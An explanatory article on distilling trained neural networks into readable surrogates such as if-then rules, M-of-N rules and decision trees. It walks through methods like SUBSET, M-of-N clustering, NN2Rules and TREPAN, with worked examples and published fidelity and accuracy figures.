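# Distilling trained neural networks into short symbolic programs and rules

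## What is extracted from a network, and for what purpose

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes each output from its input by a fixed sequence of arithmetic. Extraction is the attempt to restate that function in a form a person can read, such as a list of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a few lines of code. Craven's definition of the task, from *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), still applies. The goal is to take a trained network and its training data and produce a description that people can comprehend and that closely approximates the network's predictions.

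A network's weights are a poor description of it, and Craven gives three reasons. There are too many weights, with hundreds or thousands in the networks of his day and billions in current language models. The effect of one input usually depends on the values of others, so it can't be determined in isolation. And a concept that matters in the problem domain often corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, while each unit takes part in many such patterns.

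The first extraction methods date from 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived as interest in interpretability returned. Recent work has turned to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small transformers into short programs.

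### Three kinds of network

A feedforward network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the answer, and the hidden layers between them compute intermediate quantities that nobody specified in advance. Craven illustrates extraction with about the smallest case possible, a single output unit with five yes/no inputs. The weights on x1 to x5 are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the answer is "yes" when the total exceeds zero. Three rules describe this network exactly:

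- yes if x1 and x2 and x3
- yes if x1 and x2 and not x5
- yes if x1 and x3 and not x5

The middle rule is correct because 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the remaining inputs, x3 and x4, have weights of 4 and 0 and cannot lower that total. The answer is therefore "yes" whatever their values.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and at each step computes a new state from the old state and the current symbol, using the same weights each time. The state is the network's only record of earlier symbols. If the network correctly classifies strings by whether their brackets balance, the number of brackets still open must be recoverable from the state. A finite-state machine works similarly, moving between states as it reads symbols, but it has only finitely many states, while a hidden state can vary continuously.

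A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. Each position carries a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of a code for the token there (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) and a code for the position. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to each position a weighted average of information from across the sequence. In the GPT-2-style models that Huang and colleagues study, this average covers only that position and earlier ones. An MLP layer, which is a small feedforward network, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth is a sum of contributions that can be traced to their sources.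 A final multiplication turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

### The surrogate and its target language

A surrogate is the set of rules, tree, automaton, equation or program that stands for all or part of a trained network. The target language is the class of expressions in which the surrogate must be written. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) survey 132 extraction methods and count a language as symbolic if both people and computers can interpret it. They also borrow a stricter test, which requires a set of symbols, a grammar that can combine them in infinitely many ways, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. A fixed-size array of numbers usually fails the last two requirements.

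The target language affects how long the surrogate has to be. Craven's three rules contain nine conditions. An M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true, expresses the same function with four. The output is yes if x1 is true and at least two of x2, x3 and not-x5 are true.

Craven points out that an exact surrogate always exists when the inputs are discrete and finite in number, because at worst one can write a separate rule for every input. Five yes/no inputs give 32 such rules, and thirty give more than a billion. The hard part is therefore finding a short surrogate, so the useful measure is brevity, meaning the surrogate's size by a stated count such as rules, tree leaves, expression nodes or lines of code.

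### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how often an output is the true answer, whichever model gives it. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes both as formulas. Let X be the set of test inputs, R(x) the surrogate's answer, N(x) the network's answer and h(x) the true one. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)], for x in X

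accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)], for x in X

Agreement on outputs is the simplest measure of fidelity. Finer measures exist, but this one is enough to show that the two quantities differ. Suppose the true answer for Craven's network is "yes" exactly when x1 and x2 both hold, so that the network has learned its task imperfectly. Surrogate A is the three rules above, and surrogate B is the single rule "yes if x1 and x2". The table omits x4 because its weight is zero.

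| x1 | x2 | x3 | x5 | True answer | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no | no | no |

On these four rows, A has 100% fidelity and 50% accuracy, and B has the reverse. The gap narrows over all 32 inputs because the network errs on only four of them. A then has 100% fidelity and 87.5% accuracy, and B again has the reverse. Since these scores depend on the test set, a fidelity figure means little without the inputs it was measured on.

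Fidelity also means little without a baseline. A surrogate that always answers "no" agrees with this network on 24 of the 32 inputs, a fidelity of 75% with no conditions. The rule "yes if x1" also agrees on 24 but uses one condition, so there is no reason to choose it. Surrogate B agrees on 28 with two conditions, and A on all 32 with nine. A surrogate is on the Pareto front unless another is at least as good in both length and fidelity and better in one of them. Among plain if-then rules for this network, A, B and the constant "no" are on the front, and "yes if x1" is not. The choice among those on the front depends on what the surrogate is for.

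### Explaining the network or replacing it

Zhou argues that researchers had been using one name for two different projects. In the first, which he calls rule extraction *for* neural networks, the network stays in use and the surrogate exists to explain it. The surrogate should therefore be judged by its fidelity to the network, not by its accuracy. A surrogate that is more accurate than its network is a bad result, because it hides the network's mistakes from anyone looking for them.

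The second project is rule extraction *using* neural networks. The goal is an accurate model that people can read. Researchers train a network first because networks learn some problems better than other methods do, and they can discard it once they have the readable model. The rules are judged by their accuracy, so copying the network's errors would only make them worse. Several groups had found that their extracted rules generalized better than the networks they came from.

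United States law, for example, requires lenders to give reasons for rejected applications. A bank that keeps using a network and wants to know why it rejects people needs a surrogate that reproduces the rejections, including the wrong ones. If the bank would rather replace the network with a page of rules, it should want the rules that best predict repayment, whether or not they match the network's decisions.

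Zhou regarded the readable model as the principal goal and explanation as secondary. Later writers have often reversed this order. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) puts insight into the existing model first and reports most of its results as fidelity. But practice varies by subfield. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) found that earlier work on extracting rules from collections of decision trees compared methods by predictive performance and ignored fidelity. The work on transformers aims at explanation, since Huang and colleagues judge a program by whether it reproduces the transformer's predictions.

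The two aims conflict wherever the network is wrong, and Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, sees no coherent compromise between them. He also points out that when a network controls something, such as a car, a surrogate that steers slightly differently soon reaches situations the network would never have met, so researchers have to say whether the fidelity score covers the network's situations or the surrogate's. He criticizes several papers, including one of his own, for training a surrogate on one measure and evaluating it on another.

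### The taxonomy of 1995

The usual vocabulary for extraction methods comes from *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). As El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe it, the survey's scheme has five dimensions: the form of the rules, the "translucency" of the method (how much it uses the network's internal structure), its portability across architectures and training regimes, the quality of the rules, and the amount of computation extraction requires. Most later surveys have sorted methods by translucency, which has three values.

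**Decompositional** extraction reads the network's weights and internal activations. The classic form finds rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules that link inputs to outputs. Many of these methods assume that a trained unit is effectively either on or off, which does not hold for plenty of networks. DeepRED, which *Bern2Edge* (2026) cites as an example, extends the approach to deep networks by describing the hidden layers one at a time with decision trees.

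**Pedagogical** extraction uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs. TREPAN, described in Craven's thesis and in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries the network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. This kind of method works on any classifier, including one that a company makes available only through an interface.

**Eclectic** methods examine the units but state their rules directly between inputs and outputs.

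The boundaries between these categories have never been clear. In 1998 Tickle and colleagues added a "compositional" category, mainly for methods that extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks, because these fitted none of the existing three. Craven preferred "global" for pedagogical methods and "local" for decompositional ones, which can confuse modern readers because a local explanation now usually means an explanation of one prediction. The labels "pedagogical" and "decompositional" have nonetheless lasted. *Bern2Edge*, a paper from August 2026 on compiling networks into compact rules for small devices, uses them to classify earlier methods. The method of Huang and colleagues starts as decompositional, because it rewrites the weights as a program, but it decides which parts of the program to keep by checking the outputs.

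The 1995 scheme has four criteria for the quality of rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent when those from different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. In practice, comprehensibility is measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule, so it amounts to brevity. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, instead use the average number of tests on the way to a leaf, and also inspect the trees by eye.

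Counts of this kind are easy to compute, but a short rule can still be hard to understand. Ramon and colleagues give the example of rules over single words or single Facebook "likes", where each condition is simple but its meaning is unclear out of context. They group such features into broader categories before extracting rules, and acknowledge that measuring comprehensibility properly would require experiments with people.

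### Distillation and compilation

In machine learning, "distillation" most often means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. This closely resembles pedagogical extraction, since in both cases a second model learns from the first model's answers. But distillation produces another set of weights, not a symbolic model by the standard of Ciatto and colleagues. The smaller network takes less compute to run and is about as hard to read. Ciatto and colleagues also describe extraction as "distilling" knowledge into symbolic form, so the word can refer to either technique.

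Compilation works in the opposite direction, turning a known program into network weights that carry it out. For transformers the source language is usually RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Lindner and colleagues published a compiler for it in 2023. Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the program each network implements is known in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses them this way and mentions a collection of 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote for such tests. Because compiled weights don't resemble trained ones, it also describes an extra step that converts compiled transformers into ones with a more realistic weight distribution.

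That mismatch is one reason a working compiler does not provide a decompiler. Many different weight settings compute the same function, and training does not tend to produce the one a compiler would have produced. Theory had shown that transformers *can* carry out RASP-like computations, but Huang and colleagues note that this left open whether trained ones do so in a form people can read.

The choice of target language depends partly on the network's architecture and partly on how much of the network can be inspected. The table lists the usual pairings, most of which have exceptions.

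| Target language | A typical expression | Networks it suits | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then and M-of-N rules | "yes if x1 and at least two of these three" | Feedforward classifiers, especially with yes/no or categorical inputs | Weights and activations for decompositional methods; answers alone for pedagogical ones |
| Decision tree | A chain of tests that ends in a class | Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs, usually with the training data as a guide |
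| Finite-state machine | A few states, with a labelled arrow for each symbol | Recurrent networks that process strings of symbols | Hidden states, or answers to chosen strings |
| Equation | y = 3a² − b | Networks, or single components, with a few numerical inputs | Recorded inputs and outputs of the network or component |
| Python or similar code | A loop that updates a few whole-number variables | Recurrent networks whose hidden states fall into discrete values | Hidden states and the transitions between them |
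| RASP program | Select positions, average over them, transform the result | Transformers on tasks with a small set of symbols | All weights, and the ability to run the network with parts removed |

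## Reading if-then rules off the weights

A single unit with yes/no inputs computes a logical rule, though its weights express the rule as arithmetic. Suppose a unit has five inputs, x1 to x5, with weights of 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 0.2 and −0.1, and a bias of −6. If any two of the first three inputs are true, they contribute at least 7.9. The last two can lower this by only 0.1, so the total stays above zero even after adding the bias. If only one of the first three is true, the total is at most 4.1 + 0.2 − 6 = −1.7. The unit therefore computes "at least two of x1, x2 and x3", regardless of x4 and x5.

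Decompositional extraction applies this reasoning to a whole network:

1. Treat every hidden and output unit as a switch, which is on (1) if its total exceeds zero and off (0) otherwise.
2. For each unit, find the combinations of inputs that push the total above zero whatever the remaining inputs are.
3. Write these combinations as the rule for that unit.
4. Wherever a rule mentions a hidden unit, substitute that unit's own rule, and continue layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain.

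Craven gives a small example of the last step. An output unit is on if any of three hidden units is on. The first hidden unit requires x1 and x2, the second requires x2, x3 and x4, and the third requires only x5. Substituting these conditions into the output unit's rule gives "yes if (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5".

The result is short because the output unit is a plain "or". If the output needed two hidden units to be on together, and each had three alternative conjunctions, the substituted rule could have nine conjunctions, or 27 with a third such unit. One way to avoid this growth is to keep the hidden units in the rules as named intermediate concepts, but that only helps a reader if the names mean something.

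### Searching for subsets of inputs

Most of the computation goes into finding the combinations for each unit, which the early methods did by searching through subsets of the unit's inputs. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented one such method, KT, which learns both confirming and disconfirming rules, and demonstrated it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, wrote their own version, SUBSET, to compare with a method they thought better. SUBSET first looks for sets of positively weighted inputs that outweigh the bias, then checks which negatively weighted inputs could cancel the surplus. Craven's unit from the previous section has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. Inputs x1 and x2 together contribute 10, a surplus of 1. Since x5 could subtract 4,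 the rule has to include "not x5". Adding x3 raises the surplus to 5, which x5 cannot cancel, so "x1 and x2 and x3" is a rule without "not x5". The same check on x1 and x3 produces the third rule.

With n yes/no inputs there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctions, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. Craven explains that the signs of the weights reduce this to 2ⁿ. An input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards "on", so a rule for "on" never needs that input to be false. A unit with 30 inputs still has over a billion possible conjunctions.

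Fu and others therefore capped the number of conditions in a rule. A cap of four leaves only 31,931 candidates for 30 inputs, but it misses every rule that needs five or more conditions. Even with a cap, there can be too many rules to read. Saito and Nakano used a cap of four in 1988 and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units, according to Towell and Shavlik.

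The set of rules can be exponentially large, so a faster search wouldn't solve the problem. The unit at the start of this section needs three ordinary conjunctions: x1 and x2, x1 and x3, x2 and x3. "At least 5 of 10" needs 252, one for every choice of five inputs from ten. "At least 10 of 20" needs 184,756.

### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists were often M-of-N rules written out in full. They decided to look for the counts directly, and first published the method in 1991, as Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their idea was that inputs with nearly equal weights are interchangeable, so that only the number of true ones matters. On the five-input unit above, the method works as follows:

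1. **Cluster.** Merge the closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. The weights 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 end up together.
2. **Average.** Give every weight in a group the group's mean, here 4.0.
3. **Eliminate.** Drop any group that cannot change whether the unit is on. The large weights contribute 0, 4, 8 or 12 against a threshold of 6, and in none of these cases can 0.2 or −0.1 make a difference.
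4. **Retrain the biases.** Freeze the weights and adjust only the biases, because the earlier steps may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on. This unit needs no correction.
5. **Extract.** Write the unit as a weighted rule: on if 4.0 × (number true among x1, x2 and x3) > 6.
6. **Simplify.** Since 6 ÷ 4.0 = 1.5, the rule becomes "at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3".

Elimination depends on the threshold as well as on the size of the weights. The 1991 paper has a unit with three weights near 6.1, four near 1.1, and a threshold of 10.9. The four small weights can be eliminated even though they add up to 4.4, because they never change whether the total exceeds the threshold. One large weight plus all the small ones gives 10.5, which is below the threshold, and two large weights alone give 12.2, which is above it. If the threshold were 10.4, one large weight plus all the small ones would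 exceed it, and the rule would have to keep both groups.

The method also uses a cruder test to eliminate groups of weights. It sets each group's contribution to zero on every training example and drops the group if this never switches the unit on or off. The test removes more weights than the arithmetic alone would justify, so the simplified unit may differ from the original on inputs outside the training set.

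When several groups survive, the last step can produce more than one rule. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with a threshold of 10, one group of four inputs weighted 5.1 and another of three weighted 3.5. The unit is on if two inputs in the first group are true, or one in the first and two in the second, or all three in the second. These three rules replace 19 ordinary conjunctions. If simplification would turn a weighted rule into more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted rule. The method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially.

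### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik took rules from the biology literature, wrote them into a network's initial weights, trained the network on labelled examples, and then extracted the corrected rules. Each hidden unit therefore began with a name and a meaning, and the method assumes that training leaves that meaning roughly intact.

One task was to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. There were 106 sequences, half of them promoters, each 57 letters long. The original rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 and scored 50%. The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell uses for a protein and the DNA it cuts out. There the researchers used 1,000 sequences, and the original rules scored 61%. These are the 1993 results for fidelity, measured on the training examples:

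| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of SUBSET rules | 87% | 86% |
| Size of SUBSET rule set | 322 rules, 1,582 conditions | 364 rules, 1,072 conditions |
| M-of-N fidelity where the network was wrong | 10% | 31% |
| SUBSET fidelity where the network was wrong | 24% | 38% |

The M-of-N rule sets were far smaller. One set for promoters used nine rules to represent a network of about 3,000 links. Five of the nine still contained numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". The set was still informative. The original rules required every letter in a pattern to match, while the extracted ones accepted partial matches and ignored a group of original rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. M-of-N rules may suit this problem because a promoter works if enough of several possible bonds form between the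 DNA and a protein.

On unseen promoter sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks. They were significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET and from three methods that learn rules without a network. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules again matched the networks, but two of the three rule learners did just as well.

The last two rows of the table matter for explaining a network. On the promoter examples that the network got wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time. There are only two possible answers, so the rules were right on the other 90%. This makes them useful as a replacement for the network but poor as an explanation of it. The overall agreement figure hides this because a trained network makes few mistakes on its own training examples. That figure, 99%, should also be treated as approximate, since it cannot be higher than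 both the 98% agreement the paper reports where the network was right and the 10% where it was wrong.

Towell and Shavlik attribute the corrections to pruning. Training leaves many small weights that fit chance patterns in the training data, and extraction removes them. In their earlier tests on promoters, the rules were more accurate than the networks, and this advantage disappeared when they changed the training to reduce overfitting.

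They also tested the method on artificial problems where the right rule was known. In one, the answer was "yes" if exactly two of six conditions held. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctions of six conditions each, or a single rule combining "at least two" with "not at least three". The researchers initialized networks with corrupted versions of the rule. Whenever the network learned the problem, the M-of-N method recovered the correct rule. But with seven of the 15 corrupted versions, the network couldn't learn its training data, and extraction rarely found the rule.

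### When units are not on or off

According to the 1991 paper, the method was limited to networks built from rules, because randomly initialized ones violate its assumptions. Ordinary training doesn't sort weights into groups of similar values. Craven tried to fix this with a training penalty that pulls each unit's incoming weights towards a few shared values.

In Craven's 1996 tests, the extracted rules agreed with ordinary networks on 91.5% of unseen examples in NETtalk, a word-pronunciation task, and on 89.3% for promoters. The rule sets averaged 17.5 rules for NETtalk and 8.2 for promoters, but the NETtalk sets contained more than 600 conditions in total, an average of at least 35 per rule. The penalty had less effect than he expected. Without it, the NETtalk rules were just as accurate but had about 108 more conditions, and the promoter results hardly changed.

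Alexander and Mozer extracted rules without clustering in the mid-1990s. As Craven describes their method, it compares a unit's weights with a set of templates, each of which corresponds to one M-of-N rule, and keeps the best fit. The number of templates grows only with the square of the number of inputs, so the search takes little compute. The method still requires the unit to be either almost fully on or almost fully off.

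Many units don't output exactly 0 or 1. The networks of the 1990s usually passed each total through the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−total), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the unit that computes "at least two of x1, x2 and x3", the total lies between 1.8 and 2.3 when exactly two are true, which gives an output between 0.86 and 0.91. When all three are true, the output is above 0.99. An extraction method rounds the output to 1 in both cases.

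Suppose an output unit takes this value with a weight of 10 and has a bias of −9.5. Rounding the value to 1 gives a total of 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, so the extracted rule is "yes if at least two of the three". In the actual network, two true inputs give a total of at most 9.1 − 9.5 = −0.4. The total is positive only when all three are true, so the network computes "all three". The extracted rule is wrong on 12 of the 32 possible inputs, even though the rule for each unit looked correct in isolation.

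Steepening the curve brings the outputs closer to 0 and 1. Towell and Shavlik do this when they retrain the biases, multiplying each total by at least 5. In the example, the hidden unit's output with two true inputs would then exceed 0.999. The rule "at least two" would be correct for this modified network, although the original network still requires all three.

Craven lists further problems with unit-by-unit rules. If a network chooses among several classes by taking the output unit with the highest value, treating each output as on or off discards that comparison. When a concept is spread over many hidden units, an accurate rule for one of them describes nothing a person would recognize. Because every unit gets its own rules, a larger network produces a longer surrogate even if it computes the same function as a smaller one.

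### Exact conversion of ReLU networks

Most later networks replaced the logistic curve with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so it makes little sense to treat it as a switch. But the output is a weighted sum on either side of the threshold, so no rounding is necessary.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, exploit this. Their method describes each unit by a list of pairs, each consisting of a condition on the inputs and the formula that gives the unit's output under that condition. Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Write R for 1 if the tomato is red and 0 if it is yellow, and S for 1 if it is medium or big and 0 if it is small. The two hidden units then reduce to

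n₁ = ReLU(3R + S − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(R + S − 1)

and the network outputs "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is positive. For a yellow tomato both hidden units are zero, and the total is −1. For a red one both equal S, so the total is 2S − 1, which is positive only if S is 1. The exact surrogate is "ripe if red and medium, or red and big".

In a deeper network, the method combines the conditions from the previous layer and adds up the formulas that apply under each combination. It then splits each case again according to whether the new total is positive. To keep this manageable, every rule has to mention the features in a fixed order without skipping any. Two conditions are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, which is quick to check. The drawback is that one simple rule can turn into several longer ones. If colour comes first and only size matters, the rule "big" becomes "red and big"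 and "yellow and big".

The result has 100% fidelity by construction, on every possible input. The method does require categorical features, so Lal and Mithal sort numbers such as age into ranges before training the network. They tested it on four standard data sets, with networks that had hidden layers of six and three units. They also made a pruned version, which keeps only the rules that at least one training example satisfies. Their 2022 results were:

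| Data set | Rules, full list | Rules, pruned list | Rules to memorize the positive training cases | Fidelity, pruned list | Pruned-list fidelity where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 1,793 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 344 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 6,663 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 414 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

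The first row shows how long an exact rule list can be. The Adult Income network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It has 41 inputs once its nine features are encoded, and 277 weights and biases in all. The exact surrogate has 12,802 rules, so it is no help to a reader who found the 277 numbers opaque. It is also seven times as long as a list of every distinct positive case in the training data, although that list wouldn't reproduce the network's answers on new people.

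Lal and Mithal stress that the full list is a small fraction of the 108,864 possible combinations of feature values, but this comparison shows little because nobody would read a list of either length. The Nursery result is more encouraging, since 280 rules reproduce the network on all 12,960 possible inputs. The length of the rule list depends on the function the network has learned, and a later section covers the theory of when a short surrogate exists.

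Pruning can shorten the rule lists. Lal and Mithal sort the rules by how many training examples each one covers and plot fidelity against the share of rules kept, starting from an empty list that answers "no" to everything. Fidelity rises fastest for Adult Income, followed by Contraception, Nursery and Cars. On these curves, the pruned list for Adult Income keeps 4% of the rules and reaches 99.2% fidelity, while the one for Cars keeps 90% and reaches only 94.5%.

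Pruning makes the rules worse at reproducing the network's mistakes, a problem that Towell and Shavlik's rules also had. On Nursery and Cars, the pruned lists reproduce only about half of the network's errors on unseen examples, probably because the network errs on inputs unlike those it trained on, and pruning removes the rules for such inputs. These figures are rough because the published fractions are consistent with a test set containing only 13 network errors for Cars and 32 for Nursery. Still, anyone extracting rules to debug a network should be wary of discarding rules because no training example uses them.

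Networks with numerical inputs can also be converted exactly into multivariate decision trees, in which each test compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents one such algorithm, EC-DT, which builds the tree layer by layer from the states of the hidden units.

For example, a network might have two numerical inputs, a and b, and two hidden units, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and output "yes" if the units' sum exceeds 0.5. The tree first tests whether a − b is positive and then whether a + b − 1 is. If both are positive, the sum is 2a − 1, so the output is "yes" when a > 0.75. If only the first is positive, the output is "yes" when a − b > 0.5, and if only the second is, when a + b > 1.5. If neither is positive, the output is "no". An ordinary tree, which tests one input at a time, could only approximate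 the slanted boundaries with small horizontal and vertical steps.

Two hidden units give at most four branches, and each further unit doubles the maximum. Nine units allow 512 branches and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Many of these combinations never occur because no input produces them, but the tree can still become enormous. The individual tests are also hard to read, since each may contain a coefficient for every input. On a 41-input network, a single test can be a sum of 41 terms. Nguyen and colleagues present a second algorithm, Extended C-Net, which learns a tree from the last hidden layer to the output and then uses the weights to translate its tests back into conditions on the inputs. They report that it produced the most compact trees, but that EC-DT preserved fidelity better.

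## Growing a decision tree by querying the network

Pedagogical extraction fits a surrogate model to the network's outputs alone, so the surrogate doesn't have to grow with the number of units, and the user can cap its size in advance. The classic example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each internal node holds one test, each outcome leads to another node, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the class. Programs such as C4.5 and CART learn trees from labelled data. They pick the test that best separates the classes, divide the examples by its outcome, and repeat the process on each part. TREPAN works in much the same way, but its labels come from the network, so it can query the network for more whenever it has too few.

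### The TREPAN algorithm

TREPAN needs the trained network, the training examples and a few settings. It works as follows:

1. Run every training example through the network and record the network's answer as the example's class.
2. At each node, model the inputs that reach it, one feature at a time. Frequency counts describe categorical features. For a numerical feature, place a small bell curve on each observed value and add up the curves.
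3. Draw new inputs from this model that satisfy all the tests on the path to the node, and label them with the network. Continue until the node has a set minimum of labelled inputs, which was 1,000 in the 1995 experiments.
4. Find the single-feature test that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by building an M-of-N test around it.
5. Create a child node for each outcome. Of all the nodes still waiting, expand the one where the tree has the most fidelity to gain.
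6. Turn a node into a leaf once nearly all of its inputs belong to one class. Stop altogether when the tree reaches its size limit.

The search in step 4 adds one condition at a time and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. For example, it might go from x1 to "at least 2 of x1 and x2", and then to "at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3". A tree that tests one feature at a time would need five nodes to express that last test, which takes only one node here.

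Step 5 gives each waiting node n a score:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The score, reach × (1 − fidelity), is therefore the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node and on which the tree disagrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one node, with a fidelity of 0.9, and 10% reach another, with a fidelity of 0.5. The scores are 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node first, even though fewer inputs reach it.

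For step 6, Craven derives how many inputs a node must contain, all of one class, before it becomes a leaf. The number is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of inputs from other classes that the user will tolerate and z depends on the required confidence. With a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 95%, z is 1.645 and the node needs 52 inputs. The size limit in 1995 was 15 internal nodes. TREPAN grows the tree one node at a time, so it produces a series of increasingly large trees. Craven's 1996 version returns the one with the highest fidelity on examples held back for this purpose.

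### Why the extra inputs help

An ordinary tree learner has less data at each successive level. One of the 1995 tasks was to diagnose heart disease, with about 270 patients available for training. After four even splits, each node has about 17 patients, and a test that separates so few patients well may do so by chance. TREPAN still has 1,000 labelled inputs at that depth because the network can label invented patients as well as real ones. Collecting more true diagnoses would be expensive, but labelling more inputs with the network takes very little computation.

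The invented inputs should resemble real ones. Craven argues that a short tree usually can't match the network everywhere, so it should match it where real data occur. But TREPAN draws each feature separately, which ignores how features depend on each other. Drawing height and weight this way will produce some very tall people who weigh very little. TREPAN partly corrects for this by fitting a new model of the data at a node if the training examples there look significantly different from those higher up the tree.

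In 1996 Craven tested these components on six tasks by removing them one at a time. Without the invented inputs, fidelity fell on heart disease, on the NETtalk pronunciation task and on promoters. It barely changed on two other tasks, one of which had 20,000 examples and so needed little extra data. On the sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% without the invented inputs. Craven explains that many features in the telephone data depend on each other, so the invented inputs combined them in misleading ways. Fidelity on that task was even lower when every feature value was drawn with equal probability.

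The other refinements mattered less. Making fresh models at individual nodes had almost no effect on any of the six tasks. The scoring rule in step 5 made almost no difference either, since growing the tree a whole level at a time gave about the same fidelity. The main benefit of expanding one node at a time is finer control over the tree's size.

### TREPAN against trees learned from the data

The 1995 experiments compared TREPAN with C4.5, which learned from the true labels. The four tasks were predicting heart disease, recognizing promoters in DNA, recognizing protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting the party of US House members from their votes.

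| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein-coding DNA | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 303 | 468 | 20,000 | 435 |
| Features | 13 | 57 | 64 | 15 |
| Accuracy of network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN tree | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Conditions in C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
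| Conditions in TREPAN tree | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

On every task, TREPAN's tree was more accurate than C4.5's and less accurate than the network. The advantage over C4.5 was statistically significant on all tasks except promoters. This is a good result for someone who wants to replace a network with something readable. It may not carry over to other problems, because Craven says he chose these tasks because networks outperform tree learners on them.

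The fidelity figures are harder to judge, because the paper doesn't give the fidelity of the C4.5 trees for comparison. However, the maximum can be calculated from the accuracies, since with two classes, two models can agree on at most 100% of inputs minus the difference between their accuracies. For heart disease the difference is 13.5 points, so C4.5's tree agreed with the network on at most 86.5% of patients, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. For promoters the maximum is 93.8%, which is above TREPAN's 85.7%, and the maximums for the other two tasks are also above TREPAN's scores. Training on the network's labels probably improved fidelity on those tasks too, but this can be shown from the published numbers only for heart disease.

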